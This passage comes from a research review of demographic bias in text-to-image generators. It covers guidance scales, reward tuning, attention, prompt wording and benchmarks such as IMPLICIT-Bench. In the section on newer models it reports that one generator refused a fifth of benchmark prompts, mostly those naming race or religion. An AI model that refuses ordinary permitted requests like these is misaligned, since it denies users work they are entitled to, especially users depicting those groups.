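*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) comes closer to an experiment. It studied newer generators that use a large language model to process the prompt. These followed prompts better than older designs but had a larger demographic skew. Removing the system prompt, a fixed set of instructions that accompanies the user's request, weakened the gender associations in the encoded text. The researchers also turned the encoded text back into words, and the demographic attributes in those words matched the picture 64% of the time. Some of the skew in these systems probably enters before image generation begins, but with a match of only 64%,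 later stages could also have a considerable effect on who appears.

### Attention, objects and layout

Changing the gender word in Wu and colleagues' prompts altered much more than the person. A musician could get a different instrument, and the whole scene could be rearranged. Wu and colleagues compared pictures generated from the same seed, using a measure of visual structure on which identical pictures score 1. Stable Diffusion 1.4's "person" pictures scored 0.52 against the "woman" pictures and 0.54 against the "man" pictures.

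To find out which objects went with which gender, the researchers used this score:

object score = appearances with masculine prompts ÷ appearances with masculine and feminine prompts

In one set of pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, bow ties scored 1, baseball teams 0.91, children 0.31, meals 0.25 and families 0.11, where 0.5 means no difference between men and women. The prompts for men and women were otherwise identical, so the rest of the wording did not cause these differences.

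Cross-attention is the part of the network that controls how strongly each word in the prompt influences each region of the image as it forms. Wu and colleagues mapped these links and sorted the objects in the images by whether the prompt named them and whether attention linked them to a word. With a prompt about young women having a picnic at the park, for example, a basket is not named but is linked to "picnic", while the grass is neither named nor closely linked to any word.

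Objects not named in the prompt differed significantly between the feminine and masculine prompts in every collection, whether or not the model's attention linked them to a word. Named objects mostly did not differ significantly. The researchers therefore advise users to name the objects they want, which leaves less for the model to fill in. The advice is sensible, but the tests on named objects probably had less chance of detecting a difference, because a prompt names only a few objects.

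Attention maps show where a word has influence, but not whether attention creates the stereotype. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with edited attention layers. Its pictures of people at work were closer to an even gender split than the original model's. But an edit like this could be compensating for a skew that entered earlier, in the encoder.

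### Guidance

Guidance is easier to test, because anyone running an open model can change it and leave everything else alone. At each step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the user's prompt (the conditional prediction) and once with an empty prompt (the unconditional prediction). Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the usual way of combining them:

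guided prediction = unconditional prediction + *w* × (conditional prediction − unconditional prediction)

If *w* is 0, the prompt has no effect. If *w* is 1, the system uses the conditional prediction unchanged. Larger values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 normally uses 7.5. Some papers, including *How I Met Your Bias*, use a version of the formula in which 0 gives the conditional prediction, so their values of *w* are one lower for the same strength.

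In an idealised version of the process, the probability of a picture *x* for a prompt *c* is proportional to:

*p*(*x*) × *p*(*c* | *x*)^*w*

The first term is how likely the picture is without any prompt, and the second is how well it fits the prompt. Suppose the empty prompt produces equal numbers of men and women, and the model has learned to rate a picture of a man as fitting "engineer" four times as well as a picture of a woman. With *w* at 1, the odds of a man are 4 to 1, so 80% of the engineers are men. With *w* at 2, the odds are 16 to 1, or 94% men, and at 3 they are 64 to 1, or 98%.

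The same thing happens to any uncommon feature, which is why a larger *w* reduces variety. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes the result as sharper pictures that fit the prompt better but leave out rarer possibilities. An early paper on the technique, *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), acknowledged that users of any such method must decide whether the loss of diversity is acceptable.

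Real generators don't follow the idealised formula exactly, but experiments show a similar pattern. In *How I Met Your Bias*, researchers trained small models on data with a known skew. Low guidance could make the generated pictures less skewed than the data, while high guidance made them more skewed. Kim and colleagues varied *w* in larger generators, using prompts for 33 jobs. In FLUX.2, the share of women for a job differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points between the settings of *w* that produced the most and fewest women.

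Kim and colleagues' results also help explain why generators exaggerate male majorities more reliably than female ones. Raising *w* in FLUX.2 increased the majority gender's share in 96% of tests on mostly male jobs, but in only 40% of tests on mostly female jobs. In Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 75% and 71%.

The researchers trace this to the empty prompt. Their results imply that it produces a little over 60% women in both models. Guidance pushes pictures away from what the empty prompt would produce, so stronger guidance adds women to a job's pictures only if their share is already higher than that. The next table applies the idealised formula to three invented jobs, assuming that the empty prompt gives 62% women and that all pictures of the same gender fit the prompt equally well.

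| Women when *w* is 1 | Women when *w* is 2 | Women when *w* is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 1% |
| 55% | 48% | 34% |
| 80% | 91% | 98% |

The second job starts with a female majority and ends with a male one. The real shifts were smaller than the largest ones shown here. Where FLUX.2 exaggerated a male majority, it added 18 points to it on average. Kim and colleagues tested their explanation by shifting the empty prompt towards men, and the imbalance between male and female jobs shrank in both generators. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation. Guidance might also account for some of the amplification that Seshadri and colleagues couldn't explain.

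The number of noise-removal steps can also change the gender balance. In *How I Met Your Bias*, the share of men in Stable Diffusion 2.1's portraits of a lawyer rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased, so the share of women fell from about one in 20 to one in 77.

### Tuning towards pictures people like

Developers often refine a generator with a reward model, a program that scores pictures. Many reward models learn from people's choices between pictures, so they can pick up preferences about who appears in a picture as well as its quality. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found gender and ethnicity biases in these human choices. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that reward models trained on such choices tend to give attractive faces higher scores whatever the caption, which could be one reason generated people are so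 good-looking.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested how raising a picture's score changes the person it shows. They first searched for starting noise that made a generator draw, for example, an Asian woman in response to "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise repeatedly to raise the score, without changing the prompt. With a reward model called HPS, 89% of the pictures that began with a person who wasn't white ended with a white person. With another, ImageReward, 76% did, and 39% of the pictures that began with a woman ended with a man.

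In a separate test, the prompts named the person's race and gender. Raising the score from a third reward model, PickScore, increased the share of pictures that a filter flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. When the researchers scored closely matched pictures of men and women, reward models tended to score men higher in mostly male jobs and women higher in mostly female ones.

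The racial shift may be partly a measurement artefact. Abdel Magid and colleagues used CLIP to label race, and HPS is a modified version of CLIP, so raising the HPS score might change CLIP's label more than it changes what a person would see.

The researchers adjusted the starting noise of three fast generators without retraining any of them. Their results show which way these scores push the pictures, and tuning plausibly pushes released products the same way. Measuring that effect would require comparing a product's pictures before and after tuning.

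### Changing the scene

*ContextBias* (Kolli and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether users can weaken a stereotype by putting the person somewhere unexpected. The study covered 92 jobs and used 1,656 prompts to make 66,240 pictures with four generators: FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image. For each job, some prompts gave no scene, some gave a fitting place and activity, such as a doctor examining a patient, and others gave unrelated ones, such as a doctor exercising in a park.

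The table shows how often some features appeared, and how much that varied between the three kinds of prompt. The last column is the gap between the highest and lowest shares, averaged over the four generators.

| Job and feature | Share of pictures, by generator | Average gap between kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Dancer, woman | 98–100% | 1.0 points |
| Nurse, woman | 99% | 2.5 points |
| Mechanic, man | 94–100% | 3.8 points |
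| Baker, apron | 31–33% | 2.1 points |
| Welder, gloves | 29–32% | 2.0 points |
| Doctor, coat | 31–50% | 6.0 points |

Perceived gender barely changed. Clothing and tools were less common, but most appeared about as often in unrelated scenes as in fitting ones. The doctor's coat varied more, with a 12-point gap in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The setting, mood and framing changed more than the person did.

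Kolli and colleagues chose these examples from more than 96,000 labels to illustrate persistence, so the examples aren't typical. The study also reports that 93% of the associations between jobs and features stayed stable when the prompt's wording, place or activity varied within each kind of prompt. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average feature appeared in only about 1% of the pictures, which left little room for change. The gender results are much stronger. Four generators drew a woman in 99% of their pictures of nurses, and the scene made almost no difference, so the job title clearly outweighs the setting.

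The wording around a job can matter more when the job has no strong default gender. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, "a portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. But for a job like nursing, changing the scene may not change the gender. A prompt for a nurse exercising in a park will almost certainly still produce a woman, and a user who wants a male nurse will usually have to ask for one.

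## What happens when the prompt names the identity

Naming the gender in the prompt, as in "a male nurse" or "a woman mechanic", is the simplest way to avoid a stereotyped default. It often works, but requests that contradict a stereotype fail more often than those that match one.

### Early failures

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi and colleagues noticed that Stable Diffusion generated people with dark skin for the prompt "a poor person". When they asked for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had darker skin, and the word "white" mainly added features such as blue eyes.

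Stable Diffusion had similar trouble depicting wealthy African men. When the prompt gave an African man "his fancy house" or "his mansion", the model showed him in front of a simple hut or a run-down building. The prompt "a wealthy African man and his house" produced a man in a suit, but the house was no better. Photographs of wealthy African men with grand houses do exist, since a Google image search found one of an African man in opulent clothes outside an ornate house.

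OpenAI had added measures against bias to DALL-E, and its pictures of people at work varied in gender and skin tone. But when the prompt was "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the visibly disabled person appeared to be listening to someone else. When "blonde" replaced "disabled", DALL-E showed the woman leading the meeting, so the failure depended on the word "disabled".

Bianchi and colleagues deliberately chose striking examples and gave no failure rates for these requests. Their paper is good evidence that early generators could ignore a named identity, but users can't estimate from it how often to expect that.

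### Testing both sides of a stereotype

In September 2026, Dai, Liu and colleagues released *IMPLICIT-Bench*, a test that compares requests for and against a stereotype in the same scene. It consists of sets of three prompts, called triplets:

| Type of prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral | A mover helping with relocation |
| Stereotype | A man mover helping with relocation |
| Anti-stereotype | A woman mover helping with relocation |

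Qwen-Image, the predecessor of Qwen-Image-2.0, drew a man for the neutral prompt and also in every picture for "a woman mover".

A "neutral" prompt in this test leaves open only the attribute being tested, which is a narrower meaning than the word has elsewhere. One such prompt asks for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom, which specifies gender but not race. All four generators in the study drew a white couple.

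The stereotypes came from two collections of sentences that people had written to test language models. Dai and colleagues used a language model to turn them into 4,705 candidate triplets, and made three pictures per prompt with Qwen-Image. Two vision-language judges then scored how strongly each picture showed the stereotype, from 0 to 5. The researchers used the scores to calculate a lean:

lean = |neutral − anti-stereotype| − |neutral − stereotype|

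Suppose the neutral picture scores 4, the stereotype picture 5 and the anti-stereotype picture 1. The neutral picture is 3 points from the anti-stereotype picture and 1 point from the stereotype picture, so the lean is 3 − 1 = 2. A positive lean means the neutral picture is closer to the stereotype. The researchers kept a triplet if either judge gave it a positive average lean, which left 1,831 triplets.

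In the triplets the researchers kept, 52% of the pictures from neutral prompts showed the stereotype and 5% showed its opposite. These rates don't apply to Qwen-Image in general, because the researchers had removed scenes without a stereotyped default. Before the selection, only about a third of the triplets leaned towards the stereotype, according to one of the judges. Some triplets were also kept by chance. When the researchers made new pictures for 300 of the kept triplets, 61% leaned towards the stereotype again, compared with 9% of a sample of rejected triplets.

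The selection may also leave out some failures. If "a man mover" and "a woman mover" produce pictures with the same score, the lean is zero and the triplet tends to drop out, so the test probably has too few scenes in which naming the identity changes nothing.

### When the request contradicts the default

To measure success, a judge that hadn't seen the prompt chose which of the two attributes each picture showed, or answered "neither". Qwen-Image succeeded on 72% of pictures for stereotype requests and 48% for anti-stereotype requests. The next table groups the triplets by how many of the three neutral pictures showed the stereotype. The last column is calculated without the pictures judged "neither".

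| Generator and neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Stereotype request succeeded | Anti-stereotype request succeeded | Anti-stereotype request produced the stereotype | Anti-stereotype success without "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, none of three | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Qwen-Image, one or two | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 81% |
| Qwen-Image, all three | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% | 63% |
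| Stable Diffusion 3, none of three | 26.7% | 26.6% | 4.1% | 87% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, one or two | 76.5% | 37.2% | 22.9% | 62% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, all three | 96.4% | 37.8% | 47.6% | 44% |

In the scenes where Qwen-Image defaulted most strongly to the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for the anti-stereotype 54%. The 97% is high partly because these scenes show the stereotype even when nobody asks for it. The effect of naming an identity is clearer in the anti-stereotype requests, which raised the share of pictures showing the anti-stereotype from zero with neutral prompts to 54%. That is a large gain, but almost a third of the pictures from these requests still showed the stereotype.

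Among pictures where the judge could identify the attribute, the success rate of anti-stereotype requests fell from 93% to 63% as the default got stronger. The raw success rate doesn't show this decline. It is lowest where there is no default, because the judge often couldn't see either attribute in those pictures. Stable Diffusion 3 did worse, and where its defaults were strongest, it drew the stereotype more often than the opposite it was asked for.

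The gap held with a second judge and with new random seeds. The second judge, GPT-5.4, answered "neither" more often but still found 97% against 59% for the strongest defaults. On new seeds, the first judge found 98% against 52%. These comparisons can't prove that the default causes the failures. Women movers might be hard to draw because the training data contains few of them, which would explain both the default and the failed request.

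### Traits that a picture can't show

Many of the triplets contrast traits instead of identities, such as a smart chess player and a dumb one, so 54% is not the chance of getting a woman or a Black person on request. Even in the gender category, one triplet compares wealthy gentlemen with homeless gentlemen. A request for a dumb chess player might fail simply because stupidity is hard to show in a picture.

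Some identities are also hard to see in an image. Both explicit requests succeeded from the same seed 53% of the time for gender and 35% for the larger of the two race categories, but at most 12% for disability, nationality, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. Dai and colleagues warn against using the last four categories to judge whether a model follows a stereotype. Leaving them out barely changes the result for the strongest defaults, which stays at 54%.

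The judges make mistakes as well. One anti-stereotype prompt asked for a woman in a home office with hunting trophies. Twelve human raters gave the picture an average of 0.4 out of 5 for stereotyping, but both judges used in the selection gave it 4, apparently because they associated the trophies with men. The human raters were students from the researchers' own group, but their scores for 100 triplets ranked the three kinds of prompt in the same order as the judges' scores.

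*Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations* (Spennemann, 2025) is a smaller study that better shows how well one product, DALL-E 3, followed ordinary descriptions. ChatGPT wrote the prompts by expanding simple requests for pictures of curators, librarians and other cultural workers. DALL-E 3 got 15.6% of 710 specified details wrong. The error rate was 6.6% for name tags and clipboards but 32.4% for age and hair. In an earlier study by Spennemann, about five of the 79 pictures with a specified gender (6.3%) did not match it.

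Age was a particular problem. ChatGPT had described 58 of the curators as "middle-aged". When asked to estimate their ages from the pictures, it put 19 under 30, 30 between 30 and 40, and only nine over 40. Spennemann counted the people in their thirties as correct. If middle age starts at 40, the generator failed on 49 of the 58. The age estimates may be too low, but they fit the strong skew towards young people in pictures from neutral prompts. OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT in March 2025, so newer models may do better.

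### Newer models and refusals

Dai and colleagues tested explicit requests only on Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3. They also ran the neutral prompts on OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 and found stereotyped defaults in both. On the scale from 0 to 5, GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16, compared with 3.39 for Qwen-Image.

GPT Image 2 produced the most stereotyped pictures of the four models, but it was also the best at drawing what the prompt described. Its pictures matched the neutral prompt 99.6% of the time, compared with 87.5% for Qwen-Image and 77.9% for Stable Diffusion 3. A model that follows prompts this well may also reliably draw a woman as a mover when asked, but this study didn't test that. Its results are a reason to check whether current products follow such requests, but they aren't evidence that the products ignore them.

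A generator can also fail to return a picture. This happened with 21% of requests to Nano Banana 2, but only 0.3% of those to GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2's rate was 44% for requests in the race category and 30% for those about religion. The prompts for which it returned no picture included "Persian people described in terms of their social and cultural outlook" and "A bartender being described after taking a customer's order".

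Dai and colleagues attribute the refusals to prompts that both name a group and ask the model to describe it. But the bartender prompt doesn't name a group, and both prompts sound more like essay topics than descriptions of a picture. In Google's chat interface, the model answered some of the race and religion prompts with text, so awkward wording may explain some of the missing pictures. A plain request for "a Persian man reading a newspaper" might have worked. Even so, the refusals were concentrated in prompts about race and religion, and users who name those identities are the most likely to get no picture.

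### Several people in one picture

When a prompt describes two people, the generator has to give each one the right identity. *Reflections before the storm* (Alenichev, Kingori and Grietens, 2023) describes a failed attempt to reverse the "white saviour" stereotype, in which a researcher asked Midjourney for Black African doctors caring for suffering white children. According to Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023), the program kept drawing the children as Black, and it drew white doctors in 22 of more than 350 pictures.

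The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Overcoming AI's diversity problem when creating images* reports that Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and white suffering children separately but seemed unable to put them in the same picture. A test of single identities would have missed this problem. This was an informal exploration of a 2023 model, so the count of 22 is more useful as an illustration than as an error rate.

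Such failures can also occur without stereotypes, because generators sometimes mix up people's features. *MultiBind* (2026) tests this by giving a model reference pictures of several people and checking whether each person in the result has the right attributes. In one version of the test, GPT-Image-1.5 got between 74% and 95% of the people right, depending on the kind of attribute. Qwen-Image-Edit, a model related to Qwen-Image, got 35% to 65% right. Its errors included swapping attributes between people and blending them together.

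*MultiHuman-Testbench* (2025) evaluated about 30 models and found that even the best ones struggled to draw the right number of people without blending them. Both tests use reference pictures, so the task differs from following a written description alone. But they suggest that when a prompt asks for a Black doctor and a white patient, it is worth checking who has which role as well as whether both people appear.

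### Several identities in one person

A request for "a woman doctor" still leaves race and age to the generator. Tian and colleagues review earlier research in which pictures of disabled people showed white people by default, and often showed wheelchair users who looked sad or lonely. A user who adds "disabled" to a prompt may therefore get a white wheelchair user, and may need to specify race and type of disability to get someone else.

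Naming an identity in a prompt can also change other features of the picture. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) proposes testing for this by changing one identity in the prompt, such as gender, and checking whether another feature changes, such as apparent age or emotion. This can reveal intersectional effects, such as "woman" changing a picture differently when combined with "old" or "Black".

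Words that don't name an identity can also affect who appears. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *How Bias Binds*, studied prompts such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat" with Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the encoded text, "pink" was closely associated with women and "hat" more strongly with men. They scored the gender skew for each occupation from 200 pictures, with 0 meaning balanced. Adding details to the prompt reduced the score for nurses from 0.97 to 0.63 and raised it for secretaries from 0.59 to 0.68, but the average across occupations stayed at 0.69.

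Li and colleagues also found that the pink-hat prompt produced worse pictures of men than of women, so users who ask for an unusual combination may get the person they asked for but in a lower-quality picture.

There is much less evidence on combined identities than on single ones. Each triplet in *IMPLICIT-Bench* tests one contrast, so the benchmark's 54% can't be used to predict how often a model would draw, say, an elderly Black woman as a mover. Multiplying the success rates for age, race and gender wouldn't work either, because a model that fails on one attribute may be more or less likely to fail on another.

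### New stereotypes in place of old ones

Even when a picture shows a person with the identity named in the prompt, the rest of it can be stereotyped. De Groote and Riccio's 2026 paper, *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, reports on ten artists who used Stable Diffusion 3 to make pictures of people they expected it to misrepresent. The artists thought aloud while working and could make up to ten pictures each.

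One artist kept getting polished white women when she asked for a female AI researcher. Adding "Japanese" to the prompt changed the woman's apparent ethnicity, but it also changed the office from bright to dark, which the artist linked to a stereotype about overwork in Japan. De Groote and Riccio call this a "secondary bias", meaning a new stereotype that appears when the user tries to remove another.

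A second artist asked for a café owner in Turin who looked tired from a long shift, and changed only a few words between prompts. The "blonde" woman smiled and posed, while the "Gambian" and "Latin American" women looked serious and busy. The artist thought the images made only white women glamorous and showed everyone else working, but the Gambian and Latin American women were closer to what the prompt asked for, and the cheerful blonde woman was the clearest failure.

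These examples are suggestive, but each rests on one or a few pictures. The website made a new picture from scratch every time, so chance alone could have turned a sunny office into a dark one. The artists also chose subjects they expected to go wrong. The study is better evidence of what users run into and how they respond than of how often it happens.

Saying what not to draw was especially unreliable. The artist who wanted an AI researcher typed "no white person", "no pretty face" and "no glasses", and the generator kept drawing all three. Another artist asked for a gay man and got muscular, half-dressed white men. Asking for "non muscular", "not white" or "fully clothed" didn't help. He finally got a clothed man by setting the scene in the mountains in winter. A likely explanation is that "no glasses" still puts the word "glasses" into the prompt, whereas asking for winter describes a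 scene in which people wear coats.

Choosing different words worked better for an artist who wanted a realistic picture of a Japanese girl in a kimono. The word "kimono" produced an anime-style cartoon, even though the prompt said "realistic". "Japanese traditional ethnic costume" produced a realistic picture, but the artist thought the girl looked Chinese or Vietnamese.

### Correcting pictures for the news

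Elhosary (2025), in *Pixels of Prejudice*, tried to correct stereotypes on a larger scale, using DALL-E 3 to make 1,200 pictures for seven news topics, including poverty, migration and terrorism. Of the 300 prompts, 230 were counter-prompts, which Elhosary wrote after seeing a stereotype in earlier pictures. This is how the prompts for poverty developed:

| Prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Poor person | Distressed Black men |
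| Poor Western person | Still distressed |
| Poor resilient Western person | Still men |
| Poor woman | Distressed Black women |
| Poor Western happy woman | Exaggerated happiness |
| Poor Western resilient woman | More balanced, in Elhosary's judgement |

The sequence shows how much work a user may have to do, but the last prompt isn't a general solution. "Western" doesn't name a race, and many Black people are Western, so using the word to get images of white people relies on another stereotype. Someone illustrating an article about poverty in Nigeria would need different wording.

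Detailed prompts often helped. "Businessman" produced young Western men, but "African middle-aged businessman" produced the person described. Other stereotypes were harder to remove. Elhosary needed several attempts to get Arab protesters without a red-and-white headscarf, and some biases took four or five counter-prompts. Naming a gender could also leave stereotyped roles in place. A request for refugee women fleeing in a small boat produced women who sat passively while men rowed, but when the prompt asked for refugee men, they steered the boat themselves.

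Positive words could also change a person's appearance. Elhosary asked for a poor family in a food line and got dark-skinned people in torn clothes. Adding "hopeful" produced well-groomed people with lighter skin and blue eyes.

The study can't show how much counter-prompts help on average. Elhosary coded every picture but didn't compare the counter-prompts statistically with the neutral ones, and kept revising some prompts until the result looked balanced, which almost any method would achieve with enough attempts. Only a third of all 1,200 pictures fully matched their prompts, but that figure includes neutral and deliberately slanted prompts, so it isn't a success rate for naming an identity. The four pictures from each prompt were also nearly identical, so they provide less evidence than 1,200 independent pictures would.

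### Who has to be named

Naming the identity is clearly worthwhile for someone who needs a particular picture. If a magazine needs a picture of a Black woman surgeon, the prompt "surgeon" won't reliably produce one, however fair the generator's defaults are. A user who gets the wrong person can also easily try again if the generator is fast and cheap.

But the effort isn't the same for everyone. Where Qwen-Image's defaults are strongest, a user would need to generate about 1.03 pictures on average to get the stereotype and 1.9 to get its opposite, if every prompt were equally hard. Some prompts are much harder than others, however, and a user who wants a picture of a woman mover might never get one. De Groote and Riccio describe this extra effort as labour that the system imposes on people who want to depict marginalised groups.

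A deeper objection is that naming an identity doesn't change the default. If a model draws "a doctor" as a man unless the user says otherwise, women doctors become the exception that needs a label. In Elhosary's pictures, 75% of the people whose gender the prompt didn't specify were men, and children appeared only when a prompt asked for them. Users also have to notice what is missing before they can ask for it, which is difficult when all the pictures in a batch look alike. Even a language model rewriting the prompts in *IMPLICIT-Bench* did much better when it was told which stereotype to counter.

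Training could make the pattern last. Web captions already mention gender more often for female mechanics than for male ones. If people publish generated pictures of women labeled "woman mechanic" and pictures of men labeled "mechanic", a future model trained on them could learn the same association. None of these studies tested this, but it follows from how captions shape defaults.

Users can avoid treating women as the exception by specifying everyone's gender. Someone making ten pictures of doctors for a brochure could ask for five men and five women instead of relying on the default. This becomes tedious with more attributes, since two genders, four racial groups and three age bands give 24 combinations. The user also has to decide who belongs in the brochure, which some people will welcome and others will find uncomfortable.

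Bianchi and colleagues argue that "we cannot prompt-engineer our way" to fairness, partly because ordinary users won't take as much care as researchers. Arithmetic supports them on this point. Suppose a generator draws women in 20% of its pictures of doctors. If one user in ten asks for a woman and always gets one, the overall share rises only to 28%, because the other nine still get the default.

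## What equality, feminist and inclusive wording does

A user can ask for a doctor and add a principle, such as "if all individuals can be a doctor irrespective of their gender", instead of asking for "a woman doctor". Equality wording like this doesn't specify who should appear, so a picture of a man fits it as well as a picture of a woman. The principle is about doctors in general, but a generator usually makes each picture independently.

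A generator might respond to equality, feminist or inclusive wording by varying the person from one picture to the next, which is presumably what the user wants. It might also put several people in one picture, or draw a woman every time. Experiments have produced all of these results, and sometimes no clear change.

### Equality wording in three early models

In 2022, Bansal and colleagues tested equality wording on minDALL-E, DALL-E mini and Stable Diffusion 1.4, which are now mainly of historical interest. Their ENTIGEN test set has 246 prompts covering 25 professions, eight things a person might wear and three wedding subjects. As a placebo, they also tried adding phrases unrelated to identity, such as "if honesty is the best policy". If a phrase about honesty changes who appears as much as a phrase about gender does, the idea of equality probably isn't causing the change.

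The table gives gender diversity scores for the pictures of professions. Lower scores mean more diversity. CLIP labelled pictures of all 25 professions, but people labelled only those of police officers and doctors.

| Wording added to "a photo of a" and a job | minDALL-E, CLIP | DALL-E mini, CLIP | Stable Diffusion, CLIP | Stable Diffusion, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
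| All individuals, irrespective of their gender | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| All genders | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| All individuals, irrespective of their skin color | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| All skin color | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Honesty is the best policy | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Compassion is the basis of morality | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

In the last column, "irrespective of their gender" lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.68, but the placebo phrase about honesty lowers it further, to 0.53. The two placebo phrases also differ from each other by 0.20, more than the 0.14 difference between the equality wording and no added wording. Added wording can therefore change the score by this much without mentioning gender.

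The human scores of 0.82 and 0.68 may not belong in this table. At nine pictures per profession, two professions give at most 18 pictures, and no split of 18 or fewer pictures between men and women produces a score of 0.68. The study reports the same two scores for people wearing suits, scarves or makeup. Those scores come from about 22 usable pictures without the equality wording and 19 with it, and 18/22 and 13/19 round to 0.82 and 0.68. The profession scores are therefore probably a copying error, in which case the real effect on the police officers and doctors is unknown.

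Even correct figures would have been of little use. Stable Diffusion often drew groups in response to the equality wording, and discarding those pictures left only about three per profession. A generator equally likely to draw a man or a woman would average 0.5 on sets of three pictures, compared with 0.27 on sets of nine, so having fewer pictures makes the equality wording look worse than it should.

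The wording may also have had its effect in the discarded pictures. "All individuals" could easily lead a model to draw a group, and groups can include both men and women. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) found that two much newer generators, GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4, drew a more even mix of men and women in groups than in pictures of one person. A group of doctors may suit a user who wants to illustrate equality, but not one who needs a portrait.

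The CLIP scores for Stable Diffusion are better evidence. Both gender phrases lowered the score and both placebo phrases raised it, and the average gap of 0.23 between the two kinds of phrase is probably too large to be due to chance. The fall from 0.84 to 0.71 means about 15 of 225 pictures switched to the less common gender for their profession. But wording about skin colour also lowered the gender score, by roughly half as much, so part of the effect may have come from the word "all" or from talk of equality in general. CLIP also had to give each group picture one label, which could make the results look more varied than the individual people were.

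The other two models don't show the same pattern. In minDALL-E, "all genders" made the score much worse, and in DALL-E mini, the phrase about compassion worked better than either gender phrase. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a few phrases, especially "irrespective of their gender", can cause large changes, but they rightly don't recommend the method as a reliable way to reduce bias.

They also tried to find out why "irrespective of their gender" worked in DALL-E mini. With the phrase, the model drew men wearing makeup. When they removed it and kept the rest of the equality wording, the model again drew women for makeup and men for police officers. In the training captions they searched, the full phrase appeared only once, and all six pictures whose captions contained both "gender" and "makeup" showed women. The model therefore wasn't simply copying captioned pictures of men in makeup,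 but the researchers couldn't explain how it produced such images.

Their results for weddings are clearer. Adding "from diverse cultures" to prompts for a bride, groom or wedding lowered Stable Diffusion's score for Western and non-Western pictures from 0.92 to 0.33, while the placebo phrases left it at 0.82 and 0.92. The scores with and without "from diverse cultures" each come from about 24 usable pictures. The word "culture" may explain the drop more than "diverse" does. In the training captions, "culture" appeared alongside "Indian" 394 times and "Chinese" 322 times, but alongside "Western" only 75 times. If the model therefore associates "culture" with India and China, the word would add non-Western weddings even without a mention of diversity.

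### Gender-neutral job titles

Another approach is to avoid generic masculine job titles, such as the German "Doktor" for a doctor of either sex. In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) compared such titles with other wordings for the same jobs. Their benchmark, MAGBIG, has 3,630 prompts in nine languages, covering 150 occupations and 20 adjectives. They generated 100 portraits per prompt with each of five models, used FairFace to label gender, and measured how far each prompt's share of women was from 50%.

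| Form | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct job title, in the generic masculine where the language has one | "Accountant" | Strong skew in every model |
| Indirect description | "A person who manages finances for others as a profession" | Usually less skew, but still far from even |
| German gender star | "Jurist\*in" (lawyer) | Slightly less skew than either of the forms above |
| Feminine job title | "Juristin" (woman lawyer) | Almost only women |

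The star is meant to include people of every gender, but the models seem to treat it as a feminine form. The encoder splits "Jurist\*in" into the stem, the star and the feminine ending "in", so the only difference from "Juristin" is a symbol that seems to have little effect. The star could change a lawyer from male to female, but it didn't usually change women to men. It could therefore increase the skew for occupations that a model already draws as female. The average doesn't show this because it doesn't account for direction, and adding women brings most male-dominated jobs closer to an even split.

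Indirect descriptions also change the composition of the image. A job title usually produced a close portrait, while a description of the work often produced someone doing it against a detailed background. These images matched the original job prompt slightly less well, as measured by CLIP. They also contained fewer recognisable faces, so MultiFusion needed a median of 122 attempts to produce 100 faces, up from 109 with job titles. For CogView4, a newer model, the number rose from 100 to 106. These drawbacks matter mainly to someone who needs a headshot rather than a scene.

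Replacing a job title with a description also changes the prompt's content, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from gender-neutral language. Even in a language without masculine job titles, "accountant" may evoke a particular man at a desk, while "manages finances for others" evokes a wider range of people. Differences in results between languages also had no clear link to whether their grammar marks gender. Prompts in Chinese and Korean, which don't mark it, still produced skewed pictures.

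A low gender skew can be a sign that the model failed to follow the prompt. When Friedrich and colleagues prompted models in languages they hadn't been trained to handle, the split between men and women was close to random, but the content of the pictures was too. For example, MultiFusion's pictures for "pilot" in Japanese and Arabic didn't match the prompt. Someone who checked only the gender score might have wrongly concluded that using an unsupported language was the best way to reduce bias.

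German speakers can also write both forms in full, as in "Geologen und Geologinnen", meaning men and women geologists. Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert (2025), in *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, asked two generators for groups of people in 50 science and technical jobs. These are the shares of women:

| Wording | DALL-E 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|
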